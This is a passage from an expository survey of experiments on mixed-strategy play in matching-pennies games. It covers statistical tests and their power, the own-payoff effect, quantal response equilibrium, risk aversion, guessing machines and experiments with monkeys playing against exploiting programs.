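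If a player serves three times to each side and wins three of the six points, the probabilities that 0, 1, 2 or 3 of those wins came on the left are 1/20, 9/20, 9/20 and 1/20. If all three did, *t* falls between 0.95 and 1, and the researcher rejects half the time. If none did, *t* falls between 0 and 0.05, and the researcher again rejects half the time. The chance of a false rejection is half of 1/20 plus half of 1/20, which is exactly 5 per cent. Without the random draw, the test could not reject at that level with so few serves.

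When win rates are equal, *t* is spread exactly evenly, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on thousands of *t* values works properly. In the simulations, it wrongly rejected equal win rates 4.7 per cent of the time. The test remains valid when servers switch direction too often, as long as each choice of direction depends only on earlier directions, not on who won the points.

Because the test uses random draws, two researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions. Gauriot and colleagues therefore repeat the draw 10,000 times and report how often the joint p-value falls below 0.05. For O'Neill's players, it was below 0.05 every time. They also tried a test without random draws, based on the sum of the absolute differences in win rates. In the large simulations, this test rejected equilibrium hardly more often when play departed slightly from it than when play matched it.

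### How many choices a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a departure that is really there. For a two-sided binomial test at the 5 per cent level, the number of choices needed to detect a true probability *p*₁ with 80 per cent power is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]²/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

In matching pennies, where *p*₀ is one half, this gives:

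| True probability of heads | Loss per round to a best-responding opponent | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | about 47 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | about 195 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | about 780 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | about 19,600 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to detect it. The runs test needs about as many choices to detect a player who switches 60 per cent of the time as a frequency test needs to detect one who plays heads 60 per cent of the time, because each opportunity to switch acts like one toss of a biased coin.

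Few experiments are this long. Over 105 rounds, a test has only about an even chance of detecting a player who chooses heads 60 per cent of the time. Over 24 rounds, the length of Eliaz and Rubinstein's game, the chance is about one in ten. It would be a serious mistake to report that most players in so short a game "played the equilibrium" because the test did not reject it.

A confidence interval, the range of probabilities consistent with the data, shows how uncertain an estimate is. Someone who plays heads in 12 of 24 rounds matches the equilibrium frequency exactly, but the 95 per cent interval for their probability of playing heads runs from 0.29 to 0.71. If the true probability were at either end, an opponent who knew it could win an average of 0.42 per round.

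Testing win rates can require far more data than testing the opponent's choices directly, depending on the payoffs. In matching pennies, an opponent who plays heads 60 per cent of the time gives the matcher a win rate of 60 per cent on heads and 40 per cent on tails, a gap about as easy to detect as the opponent's bias. In the tennis example, a receiver who leans left 60 per cent of the time instead of the equilibrium two-thirds changes the server's chances of winning the point to 66.4 per cent on the left and 63.4 per cent on the right. To detect this error with 80 per cent power, a researcher would need about 400 points if they could see which way the receiver leaned, but nearly 8,000 if they could see only where the serve went and who won the point.

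Combining sequences makes a test more powerful, but its power can still be low. Walker and Wooders simulated their summed test on 40 sequences from that game. It had a 58 per cent chance of detecting receivers who leaned left half the time, and a 98 per cent chance if they leaned left only 40 per cent of the time. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that the summed test has an 8.5 per cent chance of detecting receivers who lean left 60 per cent of the time, and that their own test has a 13 per cent chance.

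In very large data sets, a test can reject equilibrium because of a trivial departure. With 7,000 sequences, the randomised Fisher method has an 85 per cent chance of detecting receivers who lean left 65 per cent of the time instead of two-thirds. That departure raises the server's best chance of winning only from 65 per cent to 65.35 per cent. A p-value doesn't measure how much a departure matters, so it needs an estimate of exploitability beside it.

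### Betting on choices the predictor has not seen

A researcher can estimate how exploitable a player is by fitting a predictor to half of the player's choices, then using it unchanged to bet on the other half. If the predictor is right *w* times in *m* rounds of matching pennies, the researcher wins an average of 2*w*/*m* − 1 per round. Against a player who tosses a coin, *w* averages *m*/2 with a standard deviation of √*m*/2, however elaborate the predictor is. In other games, the researcher plays the best reply to each forecast and compares the winnings with the value of the game.

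Scoring the predictor on the choices used to fit it can make random play look predictable. Suppose it uses both players' last two choices, which give 16 possible histories, and predicts the side that was more common after each. If a player tosses a fair coin 96 times and each history occurs six times, the more common sides will account for 63 of the 96 tosses on average, so the coin would appear 66 per cent predictable. On new tosses, the same predictor would be right half the time on average.

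The method detects any pattern that the predictor can represent, including responses to the opponent, and measures it in winnings. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent probability of showing that a predictor that is right 60 per cent of the time beats chance, a researcher needs about 150 choices for the bets alone, plus enough others to fit the predictor. If the bets fail, that is only weak evidence that the player is unpredictable, since a different predictor might succeed. And if the player's habits change between the two halves of the data, as they did for Wooders's footballers, a predictor fitted to the first half can do worse than chance on the second.

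Hirasawa and colleagues avoided the shortage by pooling results from many pairs of players. Students on an online game theory course each found a partner, played O'Neill's game for 30 rounds with real cards and sent in the results. Nobody supervised or paid them. The researchers removed 12 pairs whose records looked suspicious, which left 2,577 pairs and about 77,000 rounds. They fitted their models to 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest.

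The totals again looked like equilibrium play. People in the role of player 2 lost 41.9 per cent of rounds, close to the 40 per cent the equilibrium predicts. But if they had used the best predictor, an LSTM (a neural network that processes a sequence in order), they would have lost only 30.9 per cent.

Much of that gain requires no skill at prediction. Player 1 chose the king in 34.8 per cent of rounds, so a player 2 who always chose the king would have lost only 34.8 per cent of them. About seven of the 11 percentage points therefore come from a bias in how often player 1 chose the king, and about four from patterns in the order of play. Both figures assume that player 1 would not have noticed and adjusted.

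The network learned habits that many people share, because 30 rounds are too few to learn one person's habits. A standard psychological model of learning, in which players repeat what has paid off and form beliefs about their opponent, improved on the forecasts of a fixed mixture by less than a third as much as the network did. In a 2025 revision, Hirasawa and colleagues report that the network's advantage is noticeable only with about ten times as much data as in a typical laboratory experiment.

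## Choosing the payoffs: equal and unequal prizes

In matching pennies with equal prizes, a thoughtless guesser and an equilibrium player both choose heads about half the time. Unequal prizes can make it possible to tell the two apart by moving the equilibrium probability of heads away from one half. The rules of O'Neill's card game have a similar effect.

Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, used the payoffs of Pick-a-Hand, in which the row player wins one token for a match on one side and two for a match on the other. The column player loses whatever the row player wins, and in equilibrium both choose the one-token side two-thirds of the time. Thirty students played 200 rounds, and from the 24th round each unknowingly faced a computer that drew from the equilibrium mixture. Over the last hundred rounds, a binomial test failed to reject a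 probability of two-thirds for 10 students, and a probability of one half for 15. Those 15 would have appeared to play the equilibrium in ordinary matching pennies, where its probability is one half. Choosing each side half the time did not lower their expected payoff against an equilibrium opponent.

### Prizes and attitudes to risk

A player's attitude to risk makes no difference in ordinary matching pennies, which has only two outcomes, but it can shift the equilibrium when unequal prizes create three or more.

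Suppose the matcher earns *x* for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and nothing otherwise, while the mismatcher earns 1 for any mismatch. Let *u* be the matcher's utility from *x*, on a scale where the utility of 1 is 1 and the utility of nothing is 0. The matcher is indifferent when the mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/(*u* + 1). If *x* is 9 and the matcher cares only about average winnings, *u* is 9 and the probability is 10 per cent. If the matcher's utility is the square root of the money, *u* is 3 and the probability is 25 per cent. A researcher who sees mismatchers play heads a quarter of the time can't tell whether the mismatchers have missed the equilibrium or have cautious opponents. The matcher plays heads with probability one half in both cases, because that probability depends on the mismatcher's payoffs, which are still only 1 or nothing.

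An experimenter can get uneven odds with only two outcomes by varying the chance of winning instead of the size of the prize. O'Neill's card game and the tennis game both do this. Another method is to pay players in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize, so that nine tickets make winning it nine times as likely as one.

### One round with a large or small prize

The best-known experiment with unequal prizes is in Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). The paper presents ten games in which people behave much as theory predicts (the treasures), each paired with a version with different payoffs in which they do not (the contradictions). According to Leng and colleagues' *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023), fifty people played Goeree and Holt's matching game for one round, in five groups of ten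 with random partners.

In the original version, the winner received 80 cents and the loser 40. Goeree and Holt then changed only the matcher's payoff when both players chose heads, raising it to 320 cents in one version and cutting it to 44 in another. Instead of heads and tails, they called the actions top and bottom for one player and left and right for the other.

| Matcher's payoff for two heads | Matchers choosing heads: predicted | Observed | Mismatchers choosing heads: predicted | Observed |
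|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The altered games are not constant-sum. The payoffs add up to 120 cents unless both players choose heads, in which case they add up to 360 with the large prize and 84 with the small one. Since the mismatcher's payoffs are the same in all three versions, the matcher should choose heads half the time in each. But in the altered games, nearly all the matchers chose the side with the larger prize. Economists call it an own-payoff effect when people choose an action more often as its prize rises, although the equilibrium predicts no change or even a fall.

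The mismatchers came much closer to the prediction, but probably not through equilibrium reasoning. Because 96 per cent of matchers chose heads, a mismatcher earned an average of 78 cents from tails and 42 from heads. Any mismatcher who expected the matchers to try for the large prize would have chosen tails.

It is harder to say that the matchers made a mistake. Against mismatchers who chose heads 16 per cent of the time, heads paid the matcher 85 cents on average and tails paid 74. But 16 per cent of the 25 mismatchers is only four people, and if one of them had chosen tails instead, tails would have paid the matcher slightly more. In a single round, the opponent also has no chance to learn, so a matcher who thinks the two actions equally good loses nothing by choosing the one with the larger prize.

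### The same prizes over many rounds

Repetition shrinks the effect but does not remove it. Jack Ochs published the first of these repeated experiments in 1995, using the payoffs from the risk example above with *x* set to 1, 9 or 4. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) describes his design. Sixteen people played each game, keeping the same role throughout and meeting random opponents for 56 to 64 rounds. Ochs paid them in lottery tickets to neutralise their attitudes to risk. With equal prizes, both roles chose each action about half the time. With the prize of 9, matchers chose heads about 63 per cent of the time, according to Leng and colleagues.

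Ochs had his players state how many of their next ten choices would be heads, instead of making one choice at a time. The habit of switching too often therefore could not distort the proportions of heads and tails, but the own-payoff effect still appeared.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) ran four similar games at the California Institute of Technology, with 12 students in each session, 50 rounds of each game and payoffs in pennies. The table shows averages of the session results that Goeree and colleagues reprint.

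| Game | Matcher's prize for heads, tails | Mismatcher's prize | Matcher plays heads: predicted | Observed | Mismatcher plays heads: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 10 | 10 | 50% | 64% | 10% | 23% |
| B | 90, 10 | 40 | 50% | 63% | 10% | 25% |
| C | 360, 40 | 40 | 50% | 59% | 10% | 26% |
| D | 40, 10 | 10 | 50% | 55% | 20% | 33% |

These matchers chose heads more often than the equilibrium predicts, but less often than would have been best against their actual opponents. In game A, where mismatchers played heads 23 per cent of the time, heads paid the matcher an average of about 20 pennies a round and tails about 8, so a matcher who noticed would have played heads every time. Like the matchers, the mismatchers favoured their better action but did not always choose it. Tails won 64 per cent of the time for them and heads only 36 per cent, yet they chose heads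 in nearly a quarter of rounds.

### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this kind of behaviour into a theory. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always, and each player's probabilities are a noisy response to the other's actual probabilities, mistakes included. The usual version uses the logit formula. If heads pays *H* on average and tails pays *T*, the player chooses heads with probability

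*e*^(*H*/μ)/(*e*^(*H*/μ) + *e*^(*T*/μ)) = 1/(1 + *e*^((*T* − *H*)/μ)),

where μ measures the noise. As μ approaches zero, the player almost always chooses the better action, and the predictions approach a Nash equilibrium. When μ is very large, the player all but tosses a coin. Since μ is in the same units as the payoffs, its value is 100 times as large in cents as in dollars.

In ordinary matching pennies, the theory predicts that both players choose heads half the time at every noise level. If the mismatcher plays heads half the time, *H* equals *T* for the matcher and the formula gives one half, and the same is true with the roles exchanged. This is the only solution. The matcher's probability of heads rises with the mismatcher's, and the mismatcher's falls as the matcher's rises, so the two curves cross only once. Even a perfect fit in the symmetric game therefore can't show how carefully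 people respond to payoffs.

Unequal prizes make the noise visible. Take the constant-sum game in which the mismatcher pays three pennies for two heads. If the players choose heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, heads is worth 6*q* − 2 more than tails to the matcher and 2 − 6*p* more to the mismatcher. Putting these differences into the formula and solving both equations together gives:

| Noise μ, in pennies | Matcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays heads |
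|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

At a noise level of μ = 1, the matcher hardly responds to the larger prize, although the Nash equilibrium requires the matcher's probability of heads to drop from one half to one third. The mismatcher is close to the Nash prediction. When μ exceeds about 1.44, the matcher plays heads more than half the time, because the noisy mismatcher no longer avoids heads enough and heads pays the matcher more than tails.

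If an outsider pays the extra two pennies, as in the experiments, the theory predicts an own-payoff effect at every positive level of noise, meaning that the matcher chooses heads more than half the time. Suppose instead that the matcher chose heads at most half the time. Heads would then be at least as good as tails for the mismatcher, who would choose it at least half the time. But the matcher would then earn more from heads and choose it more than half the time, contradicting the assumption. At μ = 1, the predicted probabilities of heads are 0.60 for the matcher and 0.40 for the mismatcher, against Nash values of 0.50 and 0.33.

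Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that the theory can reproduce any pattern of choices in any such game unless the researcher adds assumptions about the errors. A good fit to a single game is therefore weak evidence for the theory. A good fit is stronger evidence when the researcher fixes the form of the errors beforehand, for example with the logit formula, and uses one noise level for several games. The argument about the outsider's prize assumes only that players choose the better action more than half the time.

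### Noise or caution?

With players who care only about average winnings, the logit version overstates the own-payoff effect in Ochs's data. The players behaved as if the large prize were worth less to them than its face value, which is what aversion to risk would produce. Goeree and colleagues designed a game to separate caution from noise. Each player had a safe action and a risky one, with these payoffs in cents:

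| | Column player safe | Column player risky |
|---|---|---|
| Row player safe | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Row player risky | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium for risk-neutral players, the row player plays safe 53 per cent of the time and the column player takes the risk 53 per cent of the time. Noise alone cannot bring the column player's figure below half. If the column player took the risk less than half the time, the risky row would have a higher expected payoff than the safe one, so the row player would choose the risky row more than half the time. The risky column would then have the higher expected payoff too, so the column player would choose it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

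Sixty-eight students in Virginia and California each played ten rounds with randomly chosen opponents. Column players took the risk only 35 per cent of the time and favoured the safe action in all six sessions. Random errors by risk-neutral players therefore don't explain the result, at least if errors are equally likely in either direction.

Goeree and colleagues then added risk aversion to the theory by setting the utility of *x* at *x*^(1 − *r*). A player with *r* = 0 is neutral towards risk, and *r* = 0.5 makes utility the square root of *x*. They estimated *r* at 0.42 from Ochs's games, 0.44 from their own and 0.43 from the four games at the California Institute of Technology. The students in the safe-and-risky experiment also made ten choices between safe and risky lotteries with no opponent, and those choices gave a somewhat lower estimate of 0.31.

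With *r* = 0.43, a prize of 90 pennies is worth only 3.5 times as much as one of 10. The Nash prediction for the mismatcher then rises from 10 to 22 per cent heads in game A, where the observed figure was 23, and from 20 to 31 per cent in game D, where it was 33. Risk aversion alone therefore explains most of the mismatchers' behaviour. But the prediction for the matcher is one half whatever *r* is, and only adding noise moves it towards the observed 64 per cent.

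The combination may also explain why quadrupling the matcher's payoffs between games B and C made so little difference. Higher stakes should make a noisy player choose more carefully, but in the estimated model they also increase the effect of caution, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Payment in lottery tickets should have made *r* zero in Ochs's games, but the estimate was the same as elsewhere. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets failed to remove risk aversion, and other evidence on the method is mixed. Alternatively, *r* may reflect something else that makes people undervalue a large prize. A model in which players misjudge probabilities fits Ochs's data almost as well, although it requires them to give small probabilities too little weight, whereas people usually give them too much. The noise estimates vary much more than those of *r*, from 0.010 to 0.150 across the three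 experiments, perhaps because payoff scales and procedures differed. A noise estimate from one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to another.

### The games in Beijing

In June 2012, Leng and colleagues had students at Tsinghua University play each of Goeree and Holt's altered games for 50 rounds. In the main sessions, the students kept their roles and faced a random opponent each round. When the large prize was for two heads, matchers chose heads 53 per cent of the time, not significantly different from one half. Mismatchers chose heads 27 per cent of the time, compared with the predicted 12.5 per cent.

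The study concludes that matchers facing the large prize showed essentially no own-payoff effect. That is true of the large-prize game on its own, but the same students also played the version with the small prize, and there the matchers chose heads only 40 per cent of the time. They chose heads 13 percentage points more often with the large prize, which is an own-payoff effect, though far smaller than the 88 points in Goeree and Holt's single round. Sessions with fixed pairs support the study's conclusion better, because matchers there chose heads slightly but significantly less than half the time when the prize for heads was large.

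In the game with the large prize, the mismatchers chose heads too often, so heads paid the matchers 65 per cent more than tails. By staying close to the equilibrium and dividing their choices almost evenly, the matchers gave up about 18 per cent of what they would have earned by always choosing heads.

Leng and colleagues suggest that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's point of view, which helps in a game where a player's mixture depends on the opponent's payoffs. They had no comparison group in another country, so this is a conjecture. Training is another possible explanation, since all the students had heard of game theory and 32 per cent had taken a course in it, whereas McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had recruited people with little or no training in it. There was weak evidence that matchers who had taken a course played closer to even odds. Individuals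 also varied widely around the averages, much as they did in O'Neill's experiment.

### Five theories and twelve games

Quantal response equilibrium has several competitors, which Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games*, compared on twelve two-by-two games without a pure equilibrium. Six were constant-sum and six were not. They are "stationary" theories, meaning that they predict the long-run frequency of each action without describing how players get there. Besides Nash and quantal response equilibrium, Selten and Chmura tested three:

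- In action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls a few of the opponent's past choices and plays the best response to that sample.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, which Osborne and Rubinstein proposed in 1998, a player recalls what each of their own actions earned on a few occasions and picks the one with the higher total.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who sees that the other action would have paid more feels a pull towards it, in proportion to the payoff missed. Losses below the level that the player could have secured with a pure strategy count double. In equilibrium the pulls in the two directions are equal on average.

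All five are hard to tell apart when applied to the constant-sum game with a heads prize of 3. The noise level is 1, and to keep the arithmetic short, action-sampling uses a sample of two observed choices and payoff-sampling uses one payoff per action.

| Theory | Matcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Quantal response | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Action-sampling | 0.48 | 0.28 |
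| Payoff-sampling | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Impulse balance | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The four alternatives describe quite different ways of thinking, but they all predict that the matcher's choice probabilities will be near one half. An experiment with this game could easily reject the Nash prediction for the matcher without distinguishing among the alternatives.

According to the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque, 864 students at the University of Bonn took part in 54 sessions of Selten and Chmura's experiment. Each student played one game for 200 rounds and earned €5 plus 1.6 cents per point. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, quantal response and Nash.

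That ranking rested partly on computational mistakes. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected them and found that Nash clearly fitted worst, while the other four concepts did about equally well. They also pointed out that impulse balance has loss aversion built in. In data from earlier experiments, the other three alternatives to Nash outperformed impulse balance once loss aversion was added to them too.

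In a reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but still argued that the two sampling theories do better than quantal response equilibrium, and that impulse balance, which has no parameter to fit, does at least as well. The two sides disagree about which description of imperfect play is best, but neither defends Nash equilibrium as the most accurate predictor of frequencies in these games.

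Machine learning can measure how much such theories leave unexplained. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-by-two games, counting each game once from each player's side. They trained a neural network to predict the choices from the payoffs, then scored each theory on a scale where 0 per cent is the accuracy of random guessing and 100 per cent is the accuracy of the network. Nash equilibrium scored 24 per cent. A model of noisy, cautious players who expect their opponents to choose at random scored 82 per cent. When other networks adjusted the noise and depth of reasoning for each game, the score rose to 97 per cent.

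This is only indirect evidence about matching pennies, because Zhu and colleagues left out every game without a pure equilibrium. Their participants also played each game once and learned no results until the end. But the 82 per cent model describes Goeree and Holt's matchers. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, heads pays a matcher an average of 180 cents with the large prize and 42 with the small one, while tails pays 60 in both cases. The finding that noise is greater in games that are harder to think through also suggests why a single value of μ does not carry over from one experiment to the next.

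### Roles and labels

All these theories assume that only the payoffs matter. For the symmetric game, the theories predict that the matcher and the mismatcher each win half the time, however the experimenter labels the roles. Eliaz and Rubinstein tested this with five versions of their 24-round game, which differed only in wording and in who moved first. The second player never saw the first player's choice before moving.

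| Version | Pairs | Who moved second | Matcher's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Misleader" and "guesser" | 55 | Matcher | 52.6% |
| The same, order reversed | 29 | Mismatcher | 48.6% |
| "Odd" and "even" | 29 | Matcher | 54.2% |
| The same, order reversed | 26 | Mismatcher | 52.1% |

In the fifth version, the two players together formed a two-letter word. One won if it was "as" or "it", and the other won if it was "at" or "is". Neither player was obviously matching anything, and the second mover won 51.1 per cent of rounds, close to chance.

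Eliaz and Rubinstein conclude that the matcher has an advantage whether moving first or second, but their table supports this less firmly than they suggest. The advantage was significant only in the two versions where the matcher moved second, and guessers who moved first won slightly less than half of their rounds. Across all four versions, matchers won about 52 per cent of 3,336 rounds, which is 2.3 standard errors above half if the rounds are independent, so the effect is probably real but small.

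A shared preference for one number does not explain the guesser's advantage. In the version with 55 pairs, misleaders chose 0 slightly more often and guessers chose 1 slightly more often. These preferences alone would have given the guesser 49.96 per cent of wins. The advantage did not fade in the second half of the game. Players repeated their last choice more than half the time, unlike most people who try to produce random sequences. Guessers were especially likely to repeat after a win and misleaders after a loss, so one correct guess tended to lead to another. By Eliaz and Rubinstein's calculation, this pattern accounts for a 51 per cent success rate, but it did not hold in the odd-and-even game, where the matcher's advantage was larger.

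Eliaz and Rubinstein also suggest two differences between the roles that could explain the advantage. One is that the matcher has the easier task. Both players have to predict the opponent's move, but the mismatcher must then reverse the prediction instead of copying it, which makes mistakes more likely. The other is that the matcher may be more inclined to think strategically. For example, being called a "guesser" may encourage a player to look for patterns, while being called a "misleader" may encourage a player to try to look random. In simulations, either difference alone produced an advantage of about the observed size.

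An edge this small matters more when the players keep going until one is well ahead, as Poe's schoolboys did with their marbles. If the matcher wins each round with probability *q*, the matcher's chance of being the first to lead by *k* wins is 1/(1 + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^*k*). When *q* is 0.526, this chance is 60 per cent for a lead of four and 70 per cent for a lead of eight.

The labels on the actions can affect play more than the names given to the players. Eliaz and Rubinstein describe a game in which one player hides a treasure in one of four boxes, marked A, B, A and A, and the other opens one box to look for it. In equilibrium both players choose each box equally often, and the seeker succeeds a quarter of the time. On a teaching website, 36 per cent of more than a thousand hiders and 47 per cent of a similar number of seekers chose the third box. That box is neither at an end nor marked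 with the odd letter, so it may have seemed the least obvious choice to both hiders and seekers. Against these hiders, a seeker who always opened the third box would find the treasure 36 per cent of the time.

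## Choosing the opponent: fixed mixtures, exploiting programs and animals

People have no incentive to play an equilibrium mixture against a computer that plays it perfectly, because every strategy then earns the same on average. Such a computer is therefore a poor opponent for testing whether people can play the mixture. How much a player gains by being unpredictable depends on which patterns the opponent can find and how it exploits them.

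### People against a computer that plays the equilibrium

Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, returned to the 30 Pick-a-Hand players whom Shachat and Swarthout had secretly switched to an equilibrium computer. They also analysed 30 other students who, under the same conditions, had played a game called Gamble-Safe:

| | Column player gambles | Column player plays safe |
|---|---|---|
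| Row player gambles | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row player plays safe | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players gamble half the time and earn 1 on average. Playing safe earns 1 for certain, so the equilibrium mixture adds risk without raising the average payoff.

Over the last hundred rounds, a binomial test rejected the equilibrium proportions for 41 of the 60 students. The runs test rejected independence for 26, and 22 of those switched too rarely, whereas people usually switch too often.

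*A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2014) reports a second experiment, in which 110 students at Xiamen University were told that they faced a computer, but not how it chose. The table shows how often the students chose the one-token side in Pick-a-Hand and the gamble in Gamble-Safe.

| Game and role | Equilibrium | Average over 200 rounds | Students failing the binomial test in the last 100 |
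|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Hand, row | 67% | 63% | 12 of 27 |
| Pick-a-Hand, column | 67% | 51% | 20 of 27 |
| Gamble-Safe, row | 50% | 48% | 15 of 28 |
| Gamble-Safe, column | 50% | 30% | 21 of 28 |

Nine of the column players in Gamble-Safe played safe more than 90 times in the last hundred rounds. None of these departures lowered anyone's expected earnings, so they are not evidence that the students couldn't play the equilibrium. People do adjust when they can gain from it. *Man versus Nash* cites three earlier studies, the first from 1962, in which people generally exploited computers that used a fixed mixture other than the equilibrium.

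### Telling a pure strategy from a mixture

A student who chooses left in 50 rounds out of 100 may have mixed throughout, or may have played left for 50 rounds and then right for 50. The binomial test gives the same result for both. The runs test distinguishes them but does not show when the student changed strategy. Shachat and his co-authors therefore used a hidden Markov model to infer the student's unobserved strategy from the choices.

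For Pick-a-Hand, the model assumes that in each round a student uses one of four strategies: always left, always right, even odds, or the equilibrium mixture of two-thirds left. Between rounds, students may switch strategies according to a table of transition probabilities. Ten lefts in a row have a probability of 1 under "always left", 1.7 per cent under the equilibrium mixture and 0.1 per cent under even odds, so a long run is strong evidence of a pure strategy. A computer repeatedly draws a possible sequence of strategies for each student, then draws new transition probabilities that fit those sequences. After thousands of repetitions, the draws show which sequences and transition probabilities are plausible.

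The estimated transition probabilities imply how often students would use each strategy in the long run:

| Strategy | Row players | Column players |
|---|---|---|
| Always left or always right | 18% | 26% |
| Even odds | 27% | 39% |
| Equilibrium mixture | 55% | 36% |

In the earlier experiment, the equilibrium mixture had a share of only 32 per cent among row players and 10 per cent among column players. The 2014 paper reports that students used even odds more often than the equilibrium mixture, but its long-run estimates for the row players show the opposite.

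The model separates pure strategies from mixtures much better than it separates one mixture from another. Distinguishing even odds from two-thirds with 80 per cent power takes nearly 70 choices from the same mixture, but students kept to a mixture for an estimated average of only 8 to 25 rounds. When Shachat and colleagues estimated the mixtures instead of fixing them in advance, the row players' equilibrium state moved from two-thirds to about three-quarters. The model also has no state for people who alternate or copy the opponent, so it would have to classify them as mixing.

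As a further check, they fitted the hidden Markov model to the first hundred rounds and used it to forecast the rest one choice at a time. For the column players in Pick-a-Hand, equilibrium forecasts did worse than assuming even odds every time. The hidden Markov model did much better than either, but barely better than forecasts based on how often each student had chosen left in the first hundred rounds.

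### The first guessing machines

Engineers built opponents that exploited patterns in people's play long before psychologists used such opponents. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories made a machine that played matching pennies against people by recording what they tended to do after particular sequences of wins, losses and switches. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3 per cent, which is about 6.5 standard errors above half.

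Shannon, who was also at Bell Laboratories, built a simpler machine. It sorted the last two rounds into eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each round and whether the player had switched between them. For each situation, it stored whether the player had repeated or switched next, the last two times the situation came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that the player would do it again. Otherwise, it guessed at random. When Shannon connected the two machines, his won about 55 per cent of the rounds.

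The short memory let Shannon's machine adapt quickly to a new habit but also made it exploitable. A player who knows the rule can do the same thing twice in a given situation, then the opposite twice, and so on. The machine then predicts wrongly every other time the situation arises and guesses at random the rest of the time, so the player wins three rounds in four. Few people could keep track of eight situations at once, so the machine usually won anyway.

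### How a laboratory opponent finds a pattern and bets on it

Many animal experiments use programs from *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game* (Lee, Conroy and colleagues, 2004). Three rhesus monkeys chose between two green disks by looking at one of them, and received a drop of juice if the computer had chosen the same disk. The monkeys were therefore the matchers, and the prize was the same on both sides. Soltani, Lee and Wang describe the three programs, which they call algorithms 0, 1 and 2, in *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game* (2006).

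Algorithm 0 chooses each side with probability one half. Algorithm 1 looks for patterns in the monkey's choices since the start of the day's session. Suppose the last four choices were left, left, right, left. The program calculates how often the monkey has chosen right overall, after a left, after right–left, after left–right–left, and after the full sequence of four. It compares each of these five frequencies with one half, using a binomial test at the 5 per cent level. If none differs significantly, it chooses at random. Otherwise, it uses the significant frequency furthest from one half to bias its choice against the monkey.

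Algorithm 2 adds four frequencies, based on the monkey's choices *and* rewards in the last one, two, three and four rounds. It can therefore detect a pattern that Algorithm 1 usually misses, in which the monkey stays after a win and switches after a loss, and so copies the computer's last choice.

The program bets cautiously. If it estimates that the monkey will choose right with probability *p*, it chooses right with probability 1 − *p*, instead of always choosing the side the monkey is less likely to pick. If the estimate is correct, the monkey wins with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A monkey that chooses right 60 per cent of the time wins 48 per cent of rounds, whereas an opponent that always chose left would hold it to 40 per cent. At 55 per cent, the monkey wins 49.5 per cent of rounds, which it could hardly distinguish from 50 per cent.

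The program also needs enough examples of each history. A two-sided binomial test cannot reject even odds at the 5 per cent level with fewer than six observations, and in a session of 500 rounds each of the 256 possible histories of four choices and their outcomes occurs only about twice on average. The longest histories therefore matter only if the animal repeats a few of them often, and in a typical session the program relies mostly on shorter ones.

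### Monkeys against three opponents

The monkeys played the algorithms in order, for thousands of rounds each. The table uses frequencies from Soltani and colleagues. The last column, calculated from those frequencies, shows how much an opponent could have won per round, for a stake of one unit, by betting on the monkey's strongest single habit, whether that was favouring one side, repeating or switching, or copying the computer.

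| Opponent | Monkey | Chose right | Stayed after a win or switched after a loss | Rewarded | Possible loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 0 | C | 70% | 67% | 50% | 0.40 |
| | E | 90% | 51% | 50% | 0.96 |
| | F | 33% | 57% | 49% | 0.35 |
| Algorithm 1 | C | 49% | 65% | 49% | 0.29 |
| | E | 51% | 73% | 49% | 0.46 |
| | F | 49% | 63% | 50% | 0.27 |
| Algorithm 2 | C | 49% | 55% | 48% | 0.10 |
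| | E | 49% | 53% | 47% | 0.07 |
| | F | 47% | 56% | 48% | 0.13 |

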